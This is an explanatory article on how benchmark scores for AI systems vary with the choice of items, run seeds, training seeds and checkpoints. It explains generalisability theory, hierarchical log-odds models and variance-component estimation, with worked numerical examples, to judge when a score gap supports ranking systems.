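# Separating item, seed and checkpoint variance in AI benchmark scores before ranking systems

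## Why a benchmark score varies

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks for measuring AI systems, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. Developers, buyers and researchers use these scores to rank systems. But besides the quality of the system, a score also depends on which questions were chosen, which answers the model happened to give that time, and which training run produced the model. Variance decomposition is the statistical practice of estimating how much each of these sources contributes to the variation in scores, and so how large a difference between two systems must be to support a ranking. Its methods come mainly from educational testing and, to a lesser extent, sensor engineering.

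Differences between benchmark scores are often small. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) gives the example of a method judged better because it scores 7.4 rather than 7.2 on MT-Bench, a benchmark on which one language model grades the answers of others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which system A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and system B gets 52. To find out whether B would stay ahead, a tester could write 100 new questions of the same kind, run both systems again on the old questions, or train both models again and test the new versions. A might come out ahead in any of these repetitions. One repetition can't replace another, because running the old questions again can't show whether the choice of questions happened to favor B.

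An item is one question or task in a benchmark. A system, the unit being ranked, is a model with its settings and, if it works as an agent, its scaffold (the software that lets it use tools and proceed in several steps). A run is one pass of a fixed system over the items. Most language models pick their words partly at random, and the run seed determines those random picks. The training seed determines the model's initial weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) or the order of its training data. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model at one point in its training.

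Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The standard error of a score is the standard deviation of that score over many repetitions of the test. For a score that averages n independently chosen items, the standard error is √(variance of one item's score / n). If each item is scored 0 or 1 and a system gets half of them right, the variance is 0.25, so with 100 items the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. B's two-point lead is well below that, and would be even if each system gave the same answers on every run.

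The formula assumes that the items are a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, as Miller (2024) states explicitly in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller gives an example with two invented models. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, which has 5,000 items, they score 65.5% and 63.0%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, which has 164 items, they score 83.6% and 86.7%, with standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 points. If the errors of the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 1.0 point on MATH and 4.4 on HumanEval. The 2.5-point gap on MATH is therefore fairly good evidence of a real difference, but the 3.1-point gap on HumanEval is hardly any evidence because it is smaller than its standard error.

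### The law of total variance

Two things make the score on an item vary. Some items are harder for the system than others, and on a given item the system may succeed in one run and fail in the next. The law of total variance states that the contributions add up:

total variance = variance between items of the expected score + mean variance within items

The expected score on an item is the average the system would score if it answered that item many times. Wang calls the variance in expected scores between items "data variance" and the variance in scores within items "prediction variance".

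Suppose a system always answers one item correctly, answers a second correctly half the time, and never answers a third correctly. Its mean success rate across the three items is 0.5. If the system answers an item correctly with probability p, the variance within that item is p(1 − p).

| Item | Success rate | Squared distance from the mean | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
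| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The variance between items is 0.167 and the mean variance within items is 0.083, for a total of 0.25. The mean score determines that total, since right-or-wrong scores with a mean of 0.5 always have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, but it doesn't determine how the total divides between the two parts. Miller works through a benchmark whose success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. It has the same mean and total variance as the three-item example, but the variance between items is 1/12 (0.083) and the mean variance within them is 1/6 (0.167). A tester who has asked every item only once cannot tell these benchmarks apart, and has to ask at least some items again to estimate the two parts.

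The split determines how much repetition can reduce the variance. If the system answers each of n items K times and the tester averages the answers, the variance of the score is (between + within/K)/n. More answers per item shrink only the within-items part, while more items shrink both parts. Repetition can therefore remove at most a third of the variance in the three-item case and two thirds in Miller's. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), an analysis of 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times, gives the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance as 1 + within/between, which is 1.5 for the three items and 3 for Miller's benchmark.

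Benchmarks with the same average score can differ in how much of their variance comes from differences between questions and how much from repeated runs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents a method for estimating this split. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes two groups of tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. One group consists of word problems about simple tables, and the other of judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when given the same question again, but their performance varied more from one question to another. Extra runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty relatively more for the logic score, and extra questions relatively more for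 the table score.

The spread between runs is only part of a score's uncertainty, though testers sometimes treat it as the whole. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports three runs of one model with different seeds. The standard deviations were below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. A small spread was to be expected, because the model was set to choose the most probable word at every step. The paper warns against using this spread to judge whether two models differ, because all three runs used the same items.

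Variance from training seeds needs a separate term. Randomness in answering affects each item separately, so lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel over a long benchmark. A training seed changes the model itself and can shift its performance on many items together, so, as Wang points out, the formula for run seeds does not apply to training seeds. If one seed happens to produce a model that is two points better across the board, even testing on 10,000 items will not average out that difference.

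### Generalisability theory

Benchmark scores vary with items, runs and training seeds, and prompts or human markers can add more variation. Educational testing has a general framework for such cases, called generalisability theory. Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats a pupil's observed score as a true score plus a single error term. Generalisability theory splits that term into parts, each with its own cause and variance. Researchers had applied the analysis of variance to test scores since the 1930s and 1940s, but the first comprehensive treatment was *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, which Lee Cronbach and three co-authors published in 1972, according to *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025). Most of the research behind it dates from the 1960s, according to *G Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2022). *Generalizability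 Theory* (Brennan, 2001) has become a standard textbook.

The theory starts from the object of measurement, which is the thing someone wants to draw a conclusion about. In a school exam this is the pupil, and in a ranking of AI systems it is the system. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the items, the run or the person marking the answers. The universe score replaces the true score and is the average the object would get over all the conditions the tester wants to generalise to. Each source of variation has a variance component, which is its share of the total variance.

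Facets can be crossed or nested. Items are crossed with systems when every system answers the same items, as on most public benchmarks. Checkpoints are nested within systems because each system has its own checkpoints. Crossing lets a tester separate an item's general difficulty from a system-by-item interaction, in which a system does better or worse on an item than its overall ability and the item's difficulty predict. *Reliability*, a chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that has memorised one question.

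The distinction matters because relative error can change the order of the systems, while absolute error can change their scores whether or not the order changes. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard items and every system attempts every item, all the scores fall by a similar amount and the ranking stays the same, so item difficulty adds only to absolute error. If the benchmark happens to contain many items that suit one system, that system moves up the ranking, so the interaction between system and item adds to both relative and absolute error. *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) uses a written driving test as an example of an absolute decision, since candidates pass or fail by the number of mistakes they make, regardless of how others do.

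Shavelson also works through invented data in which several judges time soldiers handling a revolver. The judges' average times hardly differ (a variance component of 7.35), but the judges disagree considerably about which soldiers are faster (26.25). Comparing only the judges' averages would miss this disagreement, which is the part that changes how the soldiers rank.

Rankings are less reliable when items are nested within systems, meaning that each system answers different items. In Wang's hypothetical example, system A scores 50% on this year's examination and system B scores 60% on last year's. Last year's questions may have been easier, so differences in item difficulty also add to the relative error.

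The generalisability coefficient summarises how well a test orders its objects:

generalisability coefficient = variance of universe scores / (variance of universe scores + relative error variance)

The generalizability coefficient runs from 0, where the order is all noise, to 1. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, teaching material from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives the example of an essay test with writing prompts and raters. The variance between people is 0.25. For a single prompt and a single rater, the person-by-prompt interaction has a variance of 0.15, the person-by-rater interaction 0.04, and the remainder 0.12. With three prompts and two raters, the relative error variance is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09, and the coefficient is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74. Differences in prompt difficulty and rater severity add another 0.03 to the absolute error variance,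 so the coefficient for absolute decisions is lower, at 0.68. A decision study repeats this calculation with other numbers of prompts and raters to help plan a test.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems with little change. It treats the model as the object of measurement and four scaffolds and four benchmarks as random facets, to test whether a model's rank would hold if the scaffolds or benchmarks changed. For five models, the reliability coefficient is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The model-by-benchmark interaction accounts for about 59% of the random variance, which suggests that the ranking depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. But five models are too few to settle the matter, since the interval runs from no reliability to quite good reliability.

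*ReasonBENCH* (2025) breaks variance down to the level of single items and finds that most of the explained variance comes from item difficulty and from the interactions of systems with items and with whole benchmarks. Effects of the repeat account for 1.2% of all variance in the comparison of reasoning strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. A repeat effect is a shift of a whole run's score up or down. Chance in single answers largely averages out within a run, and in this analysis it would fall into the quarter of the variance that remains unexplained. The low percentages therefore show that whole runs resemble one another, but they don't measure how steady individual answers are.

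Sensor engineers make a related distinction between repeatability, the scatter of readings taken close together, and drift, a slow movement of the readings over time. They measure both by holding the sensor's input constant and taking readings over a long period. Averaging reduces the scatter but does not remove the drift, and engineers use the Allan variance to find the timescale at which drift exceeds the scatter. A model served over the internet can also change between test days, and Stanford AIMS Lab handles such drift by adding the test occasion as another facet.

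### How the claim decides what is noise

The tester has to choose which facets should count as error, and the choice depends on what they want to conclude. Lee and Harris write that there is "no universally correct or optimal definition of replications". They describe an investigator who wants to know whether applicants to a degree course would keep their rank order with different questions on a different day. A reliability coefficient from a single sitting omits variation between days, so it will probably be too high for that purpose. Similarly, error bars based only on repeated runs omit variation between questions, so they will probably be too narrow for a ranking of AI systems that is meant to generalise to new questions.

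Testers often have to decide first whether variation between items counts as error. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because only the generalised figure includes the uncertainty from the choice of items. Testers sometimes want benchmark accuracy. Wang's two examples are a driving-theory test with a published list of questions and a set of important open problems that people want solved for their own sake. But for most benchmarks, the items are of interest only as a sample of some ability, so the item variance belongs in the error.

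This decision has a large effect on the essay test's coefficient. If the tester cares only about the three prompts in use, the person-by-prompt variance of 0.05 counts as real differences between people instead of error. NCME calculates that the coefficient then rises from 0.25/0.34 (0.74) to 0.30/0.34 (0.88). The data and marking are the same, but the higher figure applies only to those three prompts.

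For AI systems the claims in common use run from narrow to broad:

| Claim | Sources of error in the ranking |
|---|---|
| This released model beats that one on these particular items | Run seeds |
| This released model beats that one on items of this kind | Run seeds, choice of items |
| This training recipe produces better models than that one | Run seeds, choice of items, training seeds, choice of checkpoint |

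The same training recipe can produce different models, and each training run yields only one of them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured how much the scores of such models differ. It kept the training data, settings, number of training steps and benchmark the same, and varied only a seed that fixes the starting values of some trainable weights and the order of the data. The models always chose the most probable next word, so any spread in the scores had to come from training. The spread was roughly twice as large as the ±3.4 points of sampling error that a benchmark of 1,000 items implies. Until then, the project had compared recipes using one training run each, as if that spread were zero.

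A company choosing between two released models can ignore the variance from training seeds and checkpoints, because each model it is comparing is one fixed checkpoint. It still has to allow for chance in the answers and, unless its own work consists of the benchmark's items, for the choice of items. A laboratory choosing a training recipe for its next model has to allow for the seed and checkpoint as well, so a score gap that is large enough for the company may be too small for the laboratory.

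## The hierarchical model and what each test design can separate

A tester starts with one equation for the chance that a system answers an item correctly, and uses it to estimate how much items, answer noise, training seeds and checkpoints each contribute to the variance of a score. Statisticians call such an equation a hierarchical model because it describes random draws in stages, each depending on the one before.

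Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, use a two-stage version of the hierarchical model. The first stage draws a success rate for each item, and the second draws the system's answers to that item, each of which is right with that probability (a Bernoulli draw). Zhang and colleagues had four open-weight models from 2024 answer every item of four benchmarks 50 times. Their standard errors imply that for Qwen 2.5 7B on MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning problems, roughly a quarter of the variance was between items and the rest between repeated answers. For Llama 3.1 70B on the 12,187 items of MMLU-Pro, more than four fifths was between items. A tester therefore can't assume that the split for one system and benchmark holds for another.

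### The equation, term by term

The two-stage version describes one system at a time. A comparison of systems needs more terms, and adding them directly to a probability could give impossible values below 0 or above 1. Statisticians usually add them on the log-odds scale instead. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 when p is 50%, 1 when p is 73%, 2 when p is 88% and −2 when p is 12%. The full equation is:

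log(p / (1 − p)) = mean + system + item + system-by-item + training seed + checkpoint + checkpoint-by-item

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Log-odds of an average system on an average item | 0.50 |
| System | How much better or worse this system is than average | +0.40 |
| Item | How much easier or harder this item is than average | −1.00 |
| System-by-item | How much better or worse this system does on this item than its ability and the item's difficulty predict | +0.30 |
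| Training seed | Shift in ability common to all checkpoints of one training run | −0.05 |
| Checkpoint | Further shift in ability at one saved state | +0.02 |
| Checkpoint-by-item | Further shift at one saved state on this item alone | −0.17 |
| Total | | 0.00 |

In the example, the terms add up to 0, so this checkpoint's probability p of answering this item correctly is 50%. The model has no separate term for runs because each run is a new Bernoulli draw with the same p.

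The mean is a single unknown number. Each of the other six terms is a normally distributed random effect with mean zero and its own variance, called a variance component. The effects are assumed to be independent. Training seeds are nested in systems and checkpoints in training seeds, so each training run and each checkpoint has its own randomly drawn effect.

The equation has no term for a shift of a whole run, but the small repeat effects in *ReasonBENCH* suggest that this omission usually makes little difference. It also has no term for the effect of a training seed on a particular item, which may matter more. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) analyses a small language model trained with eight seeds, with ten checkpoints per seed. On some multiple-choice benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, the wrong options are by design almost as probable to the model as the right one, so a slight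 shift in those probabilities between seeds can change which option it picks. Such effects become part of the system-by-item term if a tester has one training seed per system, and mainly part of the checkpoint-by-item term if there are several.

The assumptions of normality and independence are also only approximately true. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studies a similar equation that includes terms for prompts and language-model judges. Ambiguous items are probably more sensitive to prompt wording than clear ones, which would make two of the effects dependent. In simulations with dependent effects, heavy-tailed scores and several other violations, the projected error variances were off by at most 9%. However, the simulations did not cover success rates above 90% or below 10%, or data with missing combinations,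 and AI leaderboards often have both.

### The link to item response theory

Part of the equation comes from item response theory, the branch of educational testing that models each answer separately instead of the total score. Its simplest model is the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the person − difficulty of the item

For AI systems, the ability is the mean plus the system effect, and the difficulty is the item effect with its sign reversed. Stanford AIMS Lab adds the system-by-item interaction and draws all three effects from normal distributions. The terms for training seeds and checkpoints extend the same model. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) extend it with terms for scaffolds and benchmarks and call the result a random-item, many-facet Rasch model. "Random-item" means the items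 are draws from a population, and "many-facet" means the log-odds depend on more than the system and the item.

In a Rasch model, one extra unit of ability raises the log-odds of a correct answer by one unit on every item. Real items vary in how well they separate strong systems from weak ones. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a two-parameter model, which multiplies a system's ability by a number specific to each item, called its discrimination. The difference in log-odds between two systems is twice as large on an item with a discrimination of 2 as on an item with a discrimination of 1, and it is zero on an item with a discrimination of 0.

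If a tester fits the Rasch form to items that differ in discrimination, those differences appear as system-by-item interaction. A large interaction variance can therefore arise because each system has its own odd strengths and weaknesses, or because some items separate systems better than others. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that differences in discrimination help predict how a system will do on an item it has not yet tried, while purely random interactions do not.

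In the two-parameter model, doubling every discrimination and halving every ability leaves all the probabilities the same. Qu and colleagues prove that their model determines the order of the abilities but not the distances between them. The Rasch form avoids this problem by setting every discrimination to 1.

### What each design can separate

A variance component is identified if an unlimited amount of data from a given test design would determine its value. Otherwise, the tester can estimate only the sum of that component and one or more others.

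With one run per item, the tester cannot separate the system-by-item interaction from answer noise. Suppose a system gets half of a set of equally difficult items right. It may always get the same half right and the other half wrong, which would be a strong interaction, or it may have a 50% chance on every item, which would be pure noise. With a second run, the tester can estimate the noise variance as half the share of items on which the runs disagree.

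The system must generate a new answer for each repeat. Anand sent the same answers to language-model judges several times to measure how much their grades varied. At first, the service relaying the requests returned a stored response for 99.8% of the repeats, so the measured noise was zero. Anand noticed the fault only because the study had logged an identifier for every response.

The table below shows what other designs can separate. "Rerun noise" is the variance between repeated answers to the same item by the same checkpoint. Each row assumes several systems and many items.

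| Design for each system | Identified | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| One run of one checkpoint, shared items | Item | System + training seed + checkpoint; system-by-item + checkpoint-by-item + rerun noise |
| Several runs of one checkpoint, shared items | Item; rerun noise | System + training seed + checkpoint; system-by-item + checkpoint-by-item |
| Several checkpoints from one training seed, one run each, shared items | Item; system-by-item; checkpoint | System + training seed; checkpoint-by-item + rerun noise |
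| Several training seeds, one checkpoint and one run each, shared items | Item; system; system-by-item | Training seed + checkpoint; checkpoint-by-item + rerun noise |
| Several training seeds, several checkpoints of each, several runs, shared items | All components | None |
| Several runs of one checkpoint, separate items for each system | Rerun noise | System + training seed + checkpoint; item + system-by-item + checkpoint-by-item |

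Because a checkpoint effect moves the results on all items together, a tester can estimate its variance from several checkpoints, even with a single run of each. Separating the checkpoint-by-item variance from the noise also takes repeated runs. If each system has its own items and runs only once, the tester can estimate only the sum of all the variance from item to item. If there is only one system, part of the variance is combined in the same way because, as Messing notes, no one can tell an item that is hard for every system from one that is hard for this system alone.

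When the interaction is merged with rerun noise, the tester can still work out how much the two together contribute to the score's error, because both shrink in the same way as the number of items grows. But the tester can't work out how much extra runs would help, since these reduce only the noise. Merging system, training seed and checkpoint does more harm, because luck in training then looks like a real difference between systems, and the tester can't tell from the data how much of the difference is luck.

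Real leaderboards also leave many combinations untested. Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 attempts by 54 models with 13 scaffolds at tasks from nine agent benchmarks. Too few attempts repeated the same task with the same model and scaffold to separate the interaction of all three from the answer noise. Most scaffolds appeared on only some of the benchmarks. Models and scaffolds that appear on several benchmarks link them, and without such links a tester can't tell whether a benchmark is hard or its entrants are weak. A Bayesian fit still produces an estimate where links are missing, but Hardy and colleagues warn that this estimate comes from the prior assumptions, not the data.

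### Why the shares depend on the scale

Studies often report variance components as shares of the total. These shares can be very different on the log-odds and probability scales, mainly because the two scales measure answer noise differently.

On the log-odds scale, statisticians treat each answer as having a hidden continuous score, and the answer is right if that score is above zero. The score is the sum of the terms in the equation plus random noise from a logistic distribution. The variance of this noise is always π²/3, or about 3.29, however easy or hard the items are. On the probability scale, the noise variance is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an answer is right. It is 0.25 if every answer has a 50% chance of being right, and close to zero if almost every answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

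Suppose that half of the items in a benchmark lie one unit above a system's mean log-odds and half lie one unit below. The item variance is then 1 on the log-odds scale, and its share of the total is 1/(1 + 3.29), or 23%, whatever the mean is. On the probability scale, the share depends heavily on the mean:

| Mean log-odds | Success rates on the two kinds of item | Item share, log-odds scale | Item share, probability scale |
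|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% and 27% | 23% | 21% |
| 3 | 98% and 88% | 23% | 4% |

Messing found a large gap of this kind in real data. Three language models judged whether AI responses to 141 safety prompts were safe, and about 94% of the verdicts were "safe". The judges disagreed mainly about particular responses. This item-by-judge interaction made up 44% of the variance on the probability scale and 87% on the log-odds scale, though the variance components ranked in the same order on both.

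Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. Suppose one system has an ability of 0 and another an ability of 2, and both gain 2 units of log-odds on an easier item. The stronger system leads by 2 units on both items, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. In percentages, it leads by 88 to 50 on the harder item and by 98 to 88 on the easier one. Its lead shrinks from 38 points to 10, so there is an interaction on the probability scale.

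The variance still splits exactly on the probability scale. Stanford AIMS Lab defines the system effect as the system's average success probability over all items, minus the overall average, and defines the item effect in the same way. The interaction is what these two effects leave unexplained for each pair of system and item. These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances and the rerun noise add up to the total variance of the answers.

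The probability scale is practical for ranking because most leaderboards rank systems by percentage correct, so the error is in the same units as the scores. Messing considers a linear model on this scale adequate for success rates between 30% and 70%, and recommends checking the results against a log-odds model for rates outside this range.

### Exchangeability

The equation treats items as draws from a population, although benchmark makers rarely draw them at random from one. Instead of random sampling, the model assumes exchangeability. Quantities X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable if, for every reordering π of the numbers 1 to n, the list X_π(1), …, X_π(n) has the same joint distribution as X₁, …, Xₙ. For items, this means the tester could shuffle their labels, keeping each item's answers from all systems together, without changing any probabilities. The labels therefore carry no information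 about which items are harder.

Exchangeable quantities don't have to be independent. The earlier example had three items that a system answers correctly always, half the time and never. If we pick one at random and ask it twice, the second answer has a 50% chance of being right before we see the first. If the first is right, that chance rises to 83%, because the item is more likely to be an easy one. The two answers are therefore dependent, but they are exchangeable because swapping their order doesn't change the probability of any pair of results.

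Independent quantities don't have to be exchangeable. If the tester knows that a system always gets item 1 right and gets item 2 right half the time, the answers to the two items are independent but not exchangeable, because swapping them changes the probabilities.

Bruno de Finetti proved that if a sequence of quantities can be extended without end and stay exchangeable, it behaves like independent draws from a single unknown distribution. A hierarchical model likewise treats item effects as independent draws, given their unknown variance. The theorem does not imply that the distribution is normal, which is a separate assumption.

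Whether items are exchangeable depends on what the tester knows about them. If half the items in a benchmark are about algebra and half about law, and the law items tend to be harder, an item's subject helps predict its difficulty. The items are then not exchangeable as a whole, but they may be exchangeable within each subject, which is called conditional exchangeability. The tester can account for subject by adding it to the equation as a covariate, a known characteristic that helps explain the results. Messing does something similar by dividing the item effect into a category effect and an effect of the item within its category.

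The same reasoning helps decide which conditions to treat as random draws. Messing treats rewordings of a prompt as exchangeable if they keep the same task, output format and way of reasoning. But Messing treats temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, as fixed. A model's behavior at temperature 0 differs in kind from its behavior at a high temperature, so the settings are not exchangeable.

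Covariates can sometimes account for most of the variance between groups. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages, with language as a random effect. The standard deviation between languages was 7.8 percentage points on understanding tasks and 8.8 on reasoning tasks. Scores were much lower for languages with few resources, so the languages are hardly exchangeable once we know how much text is available in each. Adding each language's resources, script, family and distance from English as predictors reduced the variance between languages by 79% on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks, leaving standard deviations of about 3.6 and 2.5 points. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since scripts and families divide the 63 languages into many small groups.

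A covariate can restore exchangeability only if the tester knows about the relevant characteristic and has recorded it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that items may come from the same source and so may not be independent, but their model does not account for this.

### A worked example

Suppose that two systems answer the same 500 items, and that the variance components on the probability scale are as follows:

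| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Item | 0.10 |
| System-by-item | 0.03 |
| Checkpoint | 0.0001 |
| Rerun noise | 0.10 |

For simplicity, the example leaves out checkpoint-by-item effects and treats each system's training seed as fixed. The checkpoint variance of 0.0001 means that a system's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.01, or one percentage point, across checkpoints. The rerun noise of 0.10 means that two runs of the same checkpoint disagree on 20% of the items.

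The four variance components sum to 0.23, which is plausible for systems that get about 64% of the items right, since right-or-wrong answers then have a variance of 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.23. The item and system-by-item variances together make up 57% of that sum. This share is the intraclass correlation between repeated answers to an item. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* reports values from 0.59 to 0.95 for models on programming problems, so the systems in the example are slightly less consistent than the least consistent of those models.

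Now suppose that a tester evaluates C checkpoints of each system, runs each checkpoint K times on N items, and averages all the answers. The score of system A is then:

score of A = mean + system A + average item effect + average interaction of A + average checkpoint effect of A + average noise of A

System B's score has the same form. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the mean, and also the average item effect, because both systems answered the same items. The result is the true difference between the systems plus the interaction, checkpoint and noise errors of each.

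The interaction averages over N items, so its variance is interaction/N. The checkpoint effect averages over C checkpoints, so its variance is checkpoint/C. The noise averages over every single answer, so its variance is rerun/(N × K × C). The errors of the two systems are independent and equally large, so the variance of the difference is twice the sum:

variance of the difference = 2 × (interaction/N + checkpoint/C + rerun/(N × K × C))

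Anand likewise doubles one system's error variance to find the smallest difference a benchmark can detect. If the systems had answered separate items, the item variance would not cancel, and the sum in brackets would also include item/N.

With one run of one checkpoint per system on the 500 items, the variance of the difference between two systems' scores is 2 × (0.03/500 + 0.0001 + 0.10/500) = 2 × (0.00006 + 0.0001 + 0.0002) = 0.00072. The standard deviation is 2.7 percentage points, so two equally good systems would score at least that far apart about a third of the time. The checkpoint variance is a thousand times smaller than the rerun variance, yet it adds half as much to the total, because averaging over 500 items reduces the rerun noise but not the checkpoint effect.

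A tester with only these results could not calculate the 2.7 points, because one run of one checkpoint gives the sum of the interaction and the noise, 0.13, but not the checkpoint variance. The standard deviation would seem to be √(2 × 0.13/500), or 2.3 points. The tester also couldn't predict how much running each system ten times would help. With the components above, ten runs would reduce the 0.13 to 0.03 + 0.10/10 = 0.04, but if the whole 0.13 were interaction, they would not reduce it.

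## Estimating the variance components

The worked example started from known variance components, but in practice a tester must estimate them from the scores, usually by analysis of variance, restricted maximum likelihood or Bayesian inference. These methods largely agree on a big test in which every system answers every item equally often. They disagree more when some combinations are missing or when a facet has few levels. A level is one instance of a facet, such as one checkpoint.

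### Analysis of variance

Analysis of variance needs balanced data, in which each of S systems answers each of N items K times. The K answers of one system to one item form a cell. From these the tester calculates four mean squares, which measure the spread of the averages and of the single answers. An average over a few answers still contains some of their noise, so most of the mean squares estimate a sum of several components:

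| Source | Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| System | N × K × Σ(system average − overall average)² / (S − 1) | rerun + K × interaction + N × K × system |
| Item | S × K × Σ(item average − overall average)² / (N − 1) | rerun + K × interaction + S × K × item |
| System-by-item interaction | K × Σ(cell average − system average − item average + overall average)² / ((S − 1) × (N − 1)) | rerun + K × interaction |
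| Rerun noise | Σ(answer − cell average)² / (S × N × (K − 1)) | rerun |

The bottom row contains only noise, so the tester starts there and works upwards by subtraction:

rerun = rerun mean square

interaction = (interaction mean square − rerun mean square) / K

item = (item mean square − interaction mean square) / (S × K)

system = (system mean square − interaction mean square) / (N × K)

Suppose ten systems each answer 500 items twice, and the mean squares are 1.06 for systems, 2.16 for items, 0.16 for the interaction and 0.10 for reruns. The rerun variance is then 0.10, the interaction variance is (0.16 − 0.10)/2 = 0.03, and the item variance is (2.16 − 0.16)/20 = 0.10, as in the worked example. The system variance is (1.06 − 0.16)/1,000 = 0.0009, which is a standard deviation of three percentage points. This variance includes luck in training, because each system has only one checkpoint.

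These estimates are right on average even if the effects are not normally distributed. But the subtraction can give a negative result, which is impossible for a variance. If the ten systems were equally good, the system and interaction mean squares would have the same expected value, and the estimated system variance would be negative slightly more than half the time.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) obtained negative variance estimates on MT-Bench in *CyclicJudge*. Five models answered the benchmark's 80 questions ten times each, and five language-model judges graded every answer from 1 to 10. The estimated variance between repeated answers was 0.266 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.076 for GPT-5.2. The estimates for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were negative because the residual mean square was larger than the mean square between repeated answers, so Zhu and colleagues followed the usual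 convention and set them to zero. They interpret the zeros as meaning that the variation is negligible next to the residual noise, not that it is absent.

Apart from chance, the estimates may also be too low because judges can differ in how they grade particular questions, and the equation counts those differences as residual noise. The differences enlarge the residual mean square but cancel when the tester compares repeated answers to the same question, since the same judges grade all ten answers. The subtraction therefore makes the estimate too low by the judge-by-question variance divided by five. If 0.5 of the 0.83 residual variance for Claude came from judge-by-question differences, the estimate would be 0.1 too low, which is more than the whole estimate for GPT-5.2. A negative estimate can therefore mean that the equation is missing a term.

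Replacing negative estimates with zero also biases the average estimate over many benchmarks upward, because it raises the lowest estimates and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Restricted maximum likelihood

Many leaderboards are unbalanced. Skipping the hardest items raises a system's average, and the expected values in the table no longer hold. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) can handle missing combinations. It assumes that the effects and noise in the equation are normally distributed, and searches for the variances that would make the scores most probable.

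The word "restricted" in restricted maximum likelihood (REML) refers to a correction for estimating averages from the same data. Suppose three checkpoints score 63, 64 and 65 points. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 2. Ordinary maximum likelihood divides this sum by 3, which gives a variance of 0.67. This is too low on average, because the mean is calculated from the same three scores and so tends to be closer to them than the true mean is. REML uses only the differences between the scores, which do not depend on the true mean. Here that means dividing by 2, which gives a variance of 1.

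For balanced data, REML gives the same estimates as analysis of variance unless one of the latter is negative. REML estimates can't be negative, but they can be exactly zero. If the checkpoint variance is estimated as zero, a tester who takes that literally will leave checkpoint variation out of the error bars, even though there may have been too few checkpoints to detect it.

REML also assumes normal noise, which right-or-wrong answers do not have. On the log-odds scale, testers can use a related method, marginal maximum likelihood, which Stanford AIMS Lab also calls empirical Bayes. For each candidate variance, it averages the probability of the observed answers over all the abilities systems might have, and it picks the variance that gives the highest average. This calculation already includes the noise, so testers do not have to subtract it. If items and systems are both random, the averaging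 involves hundreds of unknown effects at once, and software has to approximate it.

### Full Bayesian inference

REML and marginal maximum likelihood each produce one best value per component. A full Bayesian analysis produces a posterior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible set of values:

posterior probability ∝ probability of the data given the values × prior probability of the values

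The tester supplies the scores, the equation, and a prior distribution for the mean and for each standard deviation. Priors on standard deviations are easier to judge than priors on variances, because a standard deviation is in the same units as the effects. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, the right half of a normal curve centred on zero. It makes small values most likely but sets no upper limit. With a scale of 0.5, it puts 95% of the probability below 0.98 log-odds. Uppadhyay and colleagues used half-normal priors in their study of languages.

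The posterior has no simple formula in most of these models, so software draws samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. A chain moves between sets of parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The tester can then calculate any quantity for every draw. For example, if system A is ahead of system B in 93% of the draws, the probability that A is better is 93%, given the model and the priors.

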